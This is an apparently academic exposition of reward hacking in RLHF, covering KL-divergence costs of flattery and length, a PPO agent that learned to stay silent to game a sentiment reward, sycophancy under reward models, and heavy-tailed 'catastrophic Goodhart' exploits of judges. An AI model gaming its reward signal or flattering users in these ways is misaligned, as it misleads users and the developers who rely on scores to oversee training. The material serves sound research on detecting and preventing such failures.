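The evaluation has to come from a source whose errors differ from the training judge's. A second reward model trained on the same preference data may not qualify, because it can learn the same bias. An evaluator that shares only some of the judge's errors also shifts the apparent peak. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues, gold reward peaks at n = 12 or 13, but a weighted average of 80% training judge's score and 20% gold reward would peak at n = 22.

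Developers can instead use human ratings to compare KL coefficients, as the InstructGPT researchers did. These ratings are expensive, but a developer needs them only for samples from a few candidate models. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, which is too coarse to locate a peak exactly. An approximate location may be enough, since every n from 8 to 19 in the same example gives at least 95% of the maximum gold reward.

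The strength with the best average quality can still leave a bias in place. In the earlier example, β = 0.5 doubles the share of compliments from 20% to 40%. If that strength also gave the highest average rating, gains elsewhere could be hiding the harm from the extra compliments. A developer who knows which features the judge overrates should therefore count them at each candidate strength, alongside the overall rating.

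## Judge-favored features that cost little KL divergence

Features such as flattery can become more common in a model's responses while the KL divergence stays low. The divergence depends on how improbable the new responses were under the reference model, not on how much worse they are, and the reference model already produces many judge-favored features quite often.

### The price of a feature

Suppose a share p of the reference model's responses to a prompt has some feature, and the trained model gives only those responses, in their old proportions. Each of them becomes 1/p times as likely, so the log density ratio is the same for everything the model writes, and

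price of the feature = log(1/p) nats.

A model that always shows a feature has the lowest possible KL divergence from the reference model when it keeps the reference model's relative proportions among responses with that feature. The divergence is then −ln p, where p is the share of the reference model's responses that have the feature. If 20% of those responses open with a compliment, opening every response with one requires at least 1.61 nats. Six independent features at 20% each occur together in one response out of 15,625, so making all six universal requires at least 9.66 nats.

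Features that tend to occur together require less KL divergence to produce jointly than they would if they were independent. Suppose 20% of responses open with a compliment, 20% end with an offer of more help, and half of the complimenting responses also make the offer. Both features then appear in 10% of responses, so including both in every response requires 2.30 nats, compared with 3.22 if they were independent.

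Making a feature common is cheaper than making it universal:

| Share under the reference model | KL divergence to reach 80% (nats) | KL divergence to reach 100% (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 1.91 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 3.19 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 5.03 | 6.91 |

Ordinary methods use more KL divergence than this. Best-of-16 sampling reaches about 1.84 nats by the formula given earlier. If every response with a compliment outscored every response without one, best-of-16 would return a compliment 97% of the time, because only 2.8% of batches would contain none. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the larger DPO-trained model reached a KL divergence of 69, enough to make 42 independent features universal if each began in 20% of responses.

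Real improvements can be more expensive. If the reference model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, solving it every time costs 6.9 nats. The formula for π_opt shows what this means for a given β. A feature that adds b points to the score appears in most responses once

b/β > log((1 − p)/p).

At β = 0.1, a half-point bonus is enough to put a feature in most of the trained model's responses if the reference model shows it in more than 0.7% of its own. The correct solution would need a bonus of 0.69 points. Training can therefore produce a model that flatters the user nearly every time and rarely solves the problem, even if the judge gives a larger bonus for the solution than for the compliment.

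### Why the opening tokens matter

The divergences at a response's tokens add up, but each one depends on the text before it. Suppose that after opening with a compliment, the reference model usually keeps up an approving tone. A trained model that always opens this way diverges by 1.61 nats at the start. It can then give every later token the same probability as the reference model would after that opening, which adds no further divergence. Over 500 tokens, the average is 0.003 nats per token, although the tone of the whole response has changed.

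The same applies to any choice that the reference model tends to stick to, such as a bullet list, a heading style or a language. A property adds far more KL divergence if the trained model must keep departing from what the reference model usually writes. If the reference model gives the word "the" a 5% probability at every position, avoiding it adds 0.051 nats per token, or 25.6 nats over 500 tokens, which is 16 times as much as the compliment adds.

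Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that simple behaviors stay cheap whenever the reference model is a predictor of human text. They prove it for an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more prior weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data so far. Construct a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts whatever behavior earns the most reward.
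2. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, D, which it needs to describe the event and the reward. Its prior weight is therefore smaller by a factor of at most 2^D.
3. The event has never happened, so the original and the variant have predicted the data equally well. No amount of past data lowers the variant's relative weight.
4. When the event happens, the predictor still gives the reward-maximizing behavior a share of at least 2^(−D).

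Under the formula for a feature's KL divergence, the behavior adds at most D·log 2 nats. If D is 20 extra bits, that is about 14 nats, however long the behavior continues. With more training data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this increases the KL divergence extremely slowly. The people in the data might never act this way, but the predictor has too little data to rule it out.

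No real language model is such a predictor, so the researchers tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained only to predict text. They used PPO to train an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

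The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it added little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. That change added KL divergence essentially only once. With 10 nats, the agent had too small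 a budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of that budget moving toward silence and partly succeeded.

When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the KL budget, the 10-nat agent produced empty lines about as often as before and the 20-nat agent produced them more often, even though the divergence per token had fallen. They therefore recommend that developers consider total KL divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

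A KL budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something the reference model does in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the reference model, Mixtral, overestimated how often people do this, and the agent exploited the overestimate. The KL divergence needed to adopt a feature depends on how likely the reference model is to produce it, which for odd but simple behavior may be much more likely than a human would be. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned high reward here, but the experiment does not show that the behavior with the highest reward is simple in general.

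### The small-drift rule

The price formula covers features that a response either has or lacks. Length and quality vary by degree, and for them a different rule holds when the trained model stays close to the reference model. For one prompt, let F be any numerical feature. Write σ_F for its standard deviation over the reference model's responses, σ_r for the standard deviation of the judge's scores, and ρ for the correlation between the two. The covariance rule from Shapira and colleagues then becomes

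shift in the average of F ≈ ρ·σ_F·σ_r/β.

The KL divergence of π_opt is its average score divided by β, minus log Z. Under a strong penalty, the average score rises by about σ_r²/β above the reference model's average m, while log Z is about m/β + σ_r²/(2β²). Subtracting gives

KL ≈ σ_r²/(2β²), so σ_r/β ≈ √(2·KL).

Substituting this into the first formula removes both β and the scale of the scores:

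shift in the average of F ≈ ρ·σ_F·√(2·KL).

Suppose response length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.3 with the judge's score. Responses then become about 30 tokens longer at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and 15 tokens longer at 0.125 nats.

The same rule applies to gold reward. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with the judge's score, it rises by 0.4 at 0.5 nats and by 0.2 at 0.125 nats. In both cases, each point of gold reward comes with 75 extra tokens. A developer who doubles β halves both the extra tokens and the gain in gold reward. Changing the ratio between them requires different correlations, and therefore a different judge or reference model.

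Small shifts also require very little KL divergence. Moving a feature by s standard deviations takes at least about s²/2 nats, so moving it by half a standard deviation takes 0.125 nats. These amounts add up for uncorrelated features, and ten features could each move by 0.3 standard deviations within 0.45 nats.

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives an example in which the features follow a joint normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum of them. In this special case, training shifts each feature's average by exactly its covariance with the score divided by β, for every value of β.

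The rule becomes less accurate for real features as drift grows. For the compliment that starts at 20%, it predicts a rise of 19 percentage points at 0.11 nats, close to the exact 20. At 0.71 nats, it predicts 48 points, but the exact rise is 55. For a feature that starts at 50%, it predicts a rise of 59 points at 0.69 nats, but the largest possible rise is 50.

The correlations also change as the model drifts, because they depend on the model's responses. If the judge still favors longer answers at the hacking threshold, where gold reward peaks, weakening the penalty further adds length but lowers quality, so the two no longer change in proportion as β changes. A few responses with extreme scores can even reverse the direction in which a feature changes. The rule describes only the start of optimization, and only for a model that follows π_opt.

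### Length and KL divergence in trained models

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They sampled 256 answers from each trained model. In both datasets, the responses people chose were slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected, at 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for dialogue and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, and they got longer as β decreased.

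Length does not seem to account for most of the drift. The researchers also trained models with a length penalty in the DPO loss, and across all the runs, length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated. At the two smaller values of β, some of the length-penalized models wrote answers no longer than those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but their KL divergence was significantly higher. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-penalized models' win rates were close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries than those of the β = 0.5 models with answers of similar length.

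A model can make its answers much longer with little KL divergence, which helps explain the weak correlation. In the dialogue data, the standard deviation of length is nearly as large as the mean, as in an exponential distribution. If the reference model's answers follow such a distribution, doubling their average length takes only 0.31 nats. The summaries vary less, so doubling their length shifts the mean by about 2.7 standard deviations, which takes about 3.6 nats if lengths are normally distributed. The DPO models that Song and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries drifted much further than that, so two models with equally long answers can have very different divergences.

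Rafailov and colleagues looked at length in their 2024 sweep of β values and found what seems to be the opposite. For each model size and checkpoint, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted the line

log density ratio = γ × length + remainder.

The researchers recorded R², the share of the variance in the log density ratio that length explains, which is the same for the implicit reward. Length explained more of the variance in smaller models and, at every model size, when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features.

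The findings are compatible because Park and colleagues compared different runs, while Rafailov and colleagues compared responses within a run. Suppose length contributes a variance of 0.6 to the log density ratio in each of two runs, and everything else contributes 0.4 in the first and 5.4 in the second. By the small-drift approximation, the KL divergence is half the total variance, so it is 0.5 nats in the first run and 3 nats in the second. Both runs have the same preference for length, but length explains 60% of the variance in the first and 10% in the second. R² therefore falls as the KL budget grows, and KL divergence is a poor predictor of length.

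This pattern requires length to change before other features, an order that the formula for π_opt doesn't predict. In that formula, the log density ratio is the judge's score divided by β, plus a constant, so changing β leaves R² unchanged on a fixed set of responses. The fall in R² therefore suggests that networks learn the length preference before subtler ones, as Rafailov and colleagues propose. If so, a tight KL budget reduces the total change but makes length a larger share of it.

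Some of the correlation would appear even if the model didn't prefer longer responses. On a model's own responses, the amount each token adds to the log density ratio is never negative on average, so longer responses tend to have higher totals. This inflates R² by an unknown amount.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that at low KL divergence, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won less often with the length penalty than without it. This would make sense if part of the early improvement came from extra length, which GPT-4 also tends to favor.

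### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested their covariance rule by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

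The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to an instruction-tuned model. As the rule predicts, sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. The score gaps had been measured on responses from a different model, so they appear to carry over across models. Over the full set of prompts, a model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model.

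Instructions to agree or disagree can produce responses that a model would rarely give on its own, so the 30–40% figure describes the reward models better than it predicts the results of ordinary training. The effect also depends on the reference model. Under a strong penalty, the increase in agreement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference model already agrees. If the reference model endorses a false claim in 1% of its answers, the same score gap increases agreement only one-sixteenth as much as it would at 20%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge hardly becomes more sycophantic. A given increase in sycophancy therefore requires the least KL divergence on questions where the reference model's answers are already mixed.

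### What happens when a developer penalizes one feature

A developer who finds that answers are too long can subtract a length penalty from the judge's score. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that other biases can then grow. The paper used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with β = 0.02. It tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds each.

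| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the length penalty didn't change stated confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

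The covariance rule shows how this can happen. Subtracting λ points per token changes the shift in any other feature by

−λ × (covariance of the feature with length)/β.

Features that are more common in short responses therefore increase, even if they don't affect the judge's score. Hedges and qualifications add length, so a length penalty also discourages them and makes the answers sound more certain. The loss of accuracy may have a more direct cause, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a fact before stating it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

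Removing a judge's length bias can amplify its other preferences if the KL budget is fixed. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.6 with the judge's score and therefore accounts for 36% of the score's variance. If the developer removes length's influence completely and an adaptive controller returns the KL divergence to its old target, the small-drift rule predicts that every feature uncorrelated with length will shift 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 times as far. This happens because the judge's other preferences, good and bad, now account for the divergence that length used to take up. With a fixed β, those features would shift only as far as they did before.

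The reference model affects which other bias grows. The paper also analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore increase sycophancy on such posts, although sycophancy did not increase significantly on the GRPO experiment's own test.

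Checking the corrected judge on a fixed set of responses doesn't reveal the problem. The paper proves that the same correction, with identical results on such a set, can succeed with one reference model, shift the bias to another feature with a second, and reduce true reward with a third. It also retests a published method for removing length bias from five reward models. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the trained model will follow the within-prompt correlation.

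A survey of 30 papers on reducing such biases found none that had measured enough other features after optimization to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature. The survey recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimized model's own responses.

### What a tight KL budget still guarantees

A small enough KL budget limits every one of these features, including those that nobody has thought to measure. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the earlier limit on gains in gold reward, σ·√(2·KL), for any reward whose extreme values under the reference model are no more common than a normal distribution's. The same proof works for any numerical feature that meets this condition. The share of responses with a given feature can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage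 points at 0.02 nats. Unlike the small-drift rule, these limits don't depend on the judge or on reaching π_opt.

A tight KL budget also limits quality. The table gives the highest share a feature can reach and, if gold reward is normally distributed under the reference model, the largest possible gain in gold reward.

| KL budget (nats) | Feature that starts at 1% | Feature that starts at 20% | Gain in gold reward (standard deviations) |
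| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 3.6% | 28% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 66% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 36% | 86% | 1.41 |

A tight KL limit is enough to control a feature if the reference model rarely produces it, occasional lapses do little harm, and a modest gain in quality is acceptable. With a limit of 1 nat, a behavior that appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses can't appear in more than about 10% of the trained model's. The guarantee is weak for flattery, length and bullet lists, which are already common in the reference model. Any feature that starts in 20% of responses can appear in all of them at 1.61 nats, which is well within the range of ordinary training, and from that point the limit no longer restricts how often it appears.

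The limit applies to each prompt, but developers usually penalize or report the average over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 1.61 nats on 6% of prompts and nothing on the rest. The model would then flatter every time on those prompts, while the overall share of compliments would rise by only 5 percentage points. Sycophancy may follow this pattern, because Shapira and colleagues found higher scores for agreement on only a minority of prompts. Developers should therefore measure both the divergence and the feature on the kinds of prompts where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

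Changing the reference model can increase the KL divergence needed to add a feature. If supervised fine-tuning on plainer answers reduces compliments from 20% to 2% of responses, the minimum KL divergence needed to put a compliment in every response rises from 1.61 to 3.91 nats. Cohen and colleagues propose a more radical change, a cautious predictor that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns to it. If one of those hypotheses describes the trusted people correctly, a model within a given KL limit of this predictor is also within that limit of the people. The predictor's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder must go to requesting a person's help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

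## Heavy-tailed errors in the judge's scores

The KL penalty does little to prevent flattery because the reference model already flatters often. It can also fail to prevent rare responses if the judge overrates them by enough. Suppose a judge occasionally gives a response an enormous score by mistake. A model that produces such a response once in 100,000 answers can raise its average score a great deal while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

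### Light and heavy tails

The upper *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. If T(t) is the probability that a value exceeds t, the distribution is *heavy-tailed* when e^(s·t)·T(t) grows without limit for every s above zero. This means large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed, though the exponential is on the border. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with 10,000 draws from each type. The normal draws had a range of less than 10, while the heavy-tailed draws included values around 400.

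*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) classifies tails by a number θ, where T(t) shrinks roughly like exp(−t^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential one has θ = 1, and any θ below 1 gives a heavy tail. Power laws such as T(t) = t⁻³ have heavier tails than all of these.

### Fifteen points for almost no KL divergence

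Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a heavy-tailed score allows any increase in its average at any KL divergence above zero, however small. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their proof uses a simple construction. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, leaving the proportions above and below the threshold as they were. The average rises by about c or more, because every score in the enlarged part is above t. The KL divergence is at most about

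(c/t)·log(1/T(t)).

Whether this shrinks as t increases depends on the tail:

| Tail | T(t) | Approximate KL divergence | As t increases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | about exp(−t²/2) | c·t/2 | Grows |
| Exponential | exp(−t) | c | Stays the same |
| Heavy, θ = ½ | exp(−√t) | c/√t | Falls to zero |
| Heavy, power law | t⁻³ | 3c·log(t)/t | Falls to zero |

Under the power law, no score is below 1, the average score is 1.5, and the scores above any threshold t average 1.5·t. Raising the probability of exceeding t to 10/t therefore adds about 15 points to the average, whatever the threshold. The last column applies the limit on gold reward from Mroueh's result, assuming that gold reward is normally distributed under the reference model.

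| Threshold | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the trained model | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in gold reward (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The average score rises by 15 points in every row, but in the last row the trained model is almost identical to the reference model. KL divergence hardly registers the change because it uses the logarithm of the density ratio. That ratio rises from ten million in the first row to ten trillion in the last, but its logarithm doesn't even double, and the extreme responses become 1,000 times less frequent. (The chi-squared divergence moves the other way, from about 100,000 to 100 million.)

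With a light tail, the same gain requires a large KL divergence. If scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, raising the average by 15 points takes a divergence of at least 15 − log 16, or 12.2 nats. An exponential distribution with an average of 16 achieves this minimum.

Ordinary selection by score doesn't reach the low-KL solution even when the tail is heavy. With the power law, best-of-n sampling needs n of about 1,800 to add 15 points, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.5 nats. It can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so it can't produce the huge density ratios in the table.

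### From scores to trained models

Kwa and colleagues extend the construction from distributions of scores to language models. The judge scores finished texts, and a model that can set each next-token probability freely can produce any distribution over those texts. So if the judge's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model has an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the reference model.

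They also prove the reverse for light tails, where a limit on KL divergence limits the average, and the gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence. This follows from the inequality used earlier to derive the KL budget. For any positive s,

s·gain ≤ KL + log(average of exp(s·(score − mean))),

where the last average is over the reference model's responses. With a light tail, that average is finite when s is small enough. With a heavy tail it is infinite for every s, so the inequality gives no limit.

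Together, the two results describe what Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If gold reward is light-tailed but reward error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are models whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their gold reward approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. This is "catastrophic" in the sense that all the benefit of optimization disappears, although a model in the last row of the table would still give normal answers 99,999 times out of 100,000.

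A larger β_RL doesn't solve the problem in the strict case. The penalized reward has no upper bound at any β_RL, so the objective has no best solution, and the sum Z in the formula for π_opt is infinite.

Real scores have a maximum, so Z is finite, but the optimum can still be very bad. Suppose one response in a billion scores about 1,000 and the rest score around 1.5. By the earlier rule for when a feature appears in most responses, these extreme responses make up most of the optimal model's output unless β is above about 48. At β = 1, the optimal model produces almost nothing else, at a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. A β of 48 would prevent this, but an ordinary one-point difference in quality would then change the odds by only 2%.

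### Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem for reward errors that are light-tailed and independent of gold reward. Under these conditions, if gold reward has no upper limit, its average under π_opt grows without limit as β falls to zero.

In the formula for π_opt, reward error multiplies each response's probability by exp(error/β). If the error is independent of gold reward, this factor favors good and bad responses equally, so gold reward has the same distribution as it would with a perfect judge at the same β. The errors only add KL divergence that doesn't raise gold reward. For example, if gold reward and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 2 nats raises gold reward by 1.4 points, compared with 2 points under a perfect judge.

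The theorem covers all light tails, but this argument needs tails lighter than any exponential. If the error has an exponential tail with an average of 1, Z is already infinite at β = 1, so β can't go to zero.

Kwa and colleagues find the same division when a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average gold reward of the selected responses back to the reference model's average, because a response with an extremely high score most likely has ordinary quality and a very large scoring error. If the errors are lighter-tailed than exponential, the average gold reward keeps rising with the threshold.

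An exponential error gives an intermediate result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a case where gold reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. Once the threshold exceeds 1, raising it further neither increases nor decreases average gold reward. If the error averages 0.1, gold reward levels off at 0.90, up from a starting average of 0.5.

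Heavy-tailed errors can also matter at ordinary KL divergences. In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues gave gold reward twice the standard deviation of the error and applied best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, gold reward rose throughout. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it began to decline at around n = 100 to 1,000, a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats. With Lévy errors, whose tails are even heavier, it never rose significantly.

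### Errors that depend on quality

Real judges' errors are probably not independent of the responses' true quality. Kwa and colleagues point out that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so independent errors shouldn't have caused overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with high reward error tend to have features that people dislike.

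Dependence between gold reward and error isn't enough to make gold reward rise and then fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes the case where the two follow a joint normal distribution. When gold reward varies more than the error, its average among the selected responses keeps rising with the threshold, whatever the correlation between the two. It rises at a rate proportional to the covariance between gold reward and the judge's score, so in this model a judge that is useful at the start remains useful.

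Other forms of dependence do cause a decline, even with light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose error is zero on average at every level of quality, but varies only for middling responses. Gold reward is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Among the 37% of responses that score above 1, gold reward averages 0.74. Among the 1.8% that score above 4, it averages only 0.32, because nearly all of them are middling responses with a lucky error. (The paper gives the limit for very high thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the middling range, but gold reward still can't grow without limit as it would with independent errors.)

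A recent measurement suggests that real judges may have a similar problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compared reward-model scores for correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance and could therefore make up most of the highest-scoring answers. This can happen without heavy tails. Suppose half of the answers are correct and both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then 66% of answers scoring above 1 are correct, but only 50% of those above 3 and 7% of those above 5. Keeping only answers above 5 takes about 8.4 nats of KL divergence.

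When the judge's error is heavy-tailed and depends on gold reward, optimization can lower gold reward. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors occur on the worst responses, and average gold reward falls to zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. Doubling the threshold divides gold reward by 4 if the error's tail is t⁻², and by 16 if it is t⁻⁴, which is a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that gold reward can fall without limit if the error's tail is heaviest for the worst responses. The weight of the tail is therefore not enough to predict how much gold reward will fall.

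### Tail measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light-tailed distribution.

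Random sampling gives little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme Starling scores. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its log probability under Llama was −1,340. A model that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. (The paper prints 0.026, but 1% of the difference between the two scores is 0.019.) If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by up to 5.2 standard deviations.

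Later measurements on ordinary text gave similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to a small model's attempts at competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fitted a normal tail in all nine additional cases tested. Zhang and colleagues also say that commonly used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts.

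However, the scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution when Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a model to attack the same Skywork reward model. They gave the reward model the response's token IDs directly, without the prompt, so the model being trained could search for meaningless sequences with abnormally high scores. As the KL divergence rose, the Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

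So the same judge's errors can look light-tailed on ordinary answers and much heavier-tailed on answers from a model trained to exploit it. This doesn't confirm the theorem, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference model, and a tail heavier than a normal distribution's may still be light. It does show a limit of measuring tails before training, since a sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about any kind of response rarer than one in 16,000. A model could give a one-in-16,000 kind of response every time with a KL divergence of 9.7 nats from the reference model.

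*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) provides weaker evidence. It scored every vocabulary token that its reward models shared and found that each model's scores had a long right tail. However, a skewed distribution isn't necessarily heavy-tailed, and single tokens are unlike the responses a judge normally scores.

All these measurements are of the judge's score, not the reward error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because otherwise two heavy tails would have to cancel out. They don't rule out heavier tails in other reward models, including OpenAI's and future ones.

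### Whether training finds the extreme responses

The theorem shows that models with a high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the power-law example, one response in a billion scores above 1,000. If a training run sampled a million responses from the reference model, the highest score would typically be about 100. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary penalized training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which could allow gold reward to rise.

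They are more pessimistic about a capped KL divergence, including one held near a target by an adaptive coefficient. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the judge, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits need more KL divergence, so under a cap the model must give up some quality or exploit the judge less often. When most of the score already comes from exploits, giving up quality lowers the score less.

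Training finds extreme responses more easily when the score rises gradually toward them. Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with an adaptive penalty and a KL target of 0.5. Their proxy reward added an artificial heavy-tailed error, based on how often a response contained the word "the", to a gold reward from a reward model. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They hadn't clipped the rewards, and they note that clipping would have prevented this.

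Zhang and colleagues varied how heavy the tail of the proxy scores was, without changing their order, by raising the size of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these scores using GRPO with β = 1, and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. With the heavier tails, gold reward rose and then collapsed as KL divergence increased, while proxy reward generally kept rising. Penalties that weigh large density ratios more heavily prevented the collapse.

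But the transformation also changes the scale of the scores. At the eighth power, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561, so the same β restrains the model far less when it chooses between responses with those scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the tail's shape and how much from a weaker effective penalty.

### Bounded rewards

The strict result does not hold if the judge's scores have a limit. If every score in the power-law example were capped at 10, raising the share of top-scoring responses to 1% would add at most 0.09 points instead of 15. In theory, every language-model judge already has such a limit, because the number of responses up to a given maximum length is finite. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

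The limit must apply to each score, not just to their average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function, such as σ, to the average score. A few enormous scores can bring this objective close to its maximum. Raising the average further then gains little, so the best strategy is to reduce the KL divergence toward zero, and gold reward falls back to the reference model's level.

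In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces each score r with the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model, and averages the result over several reference responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average is the probability that the judge would prefer the new response to a reference response. A response that scores 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above gets 0.99995, so extreme scores add almost nothing to the reward.

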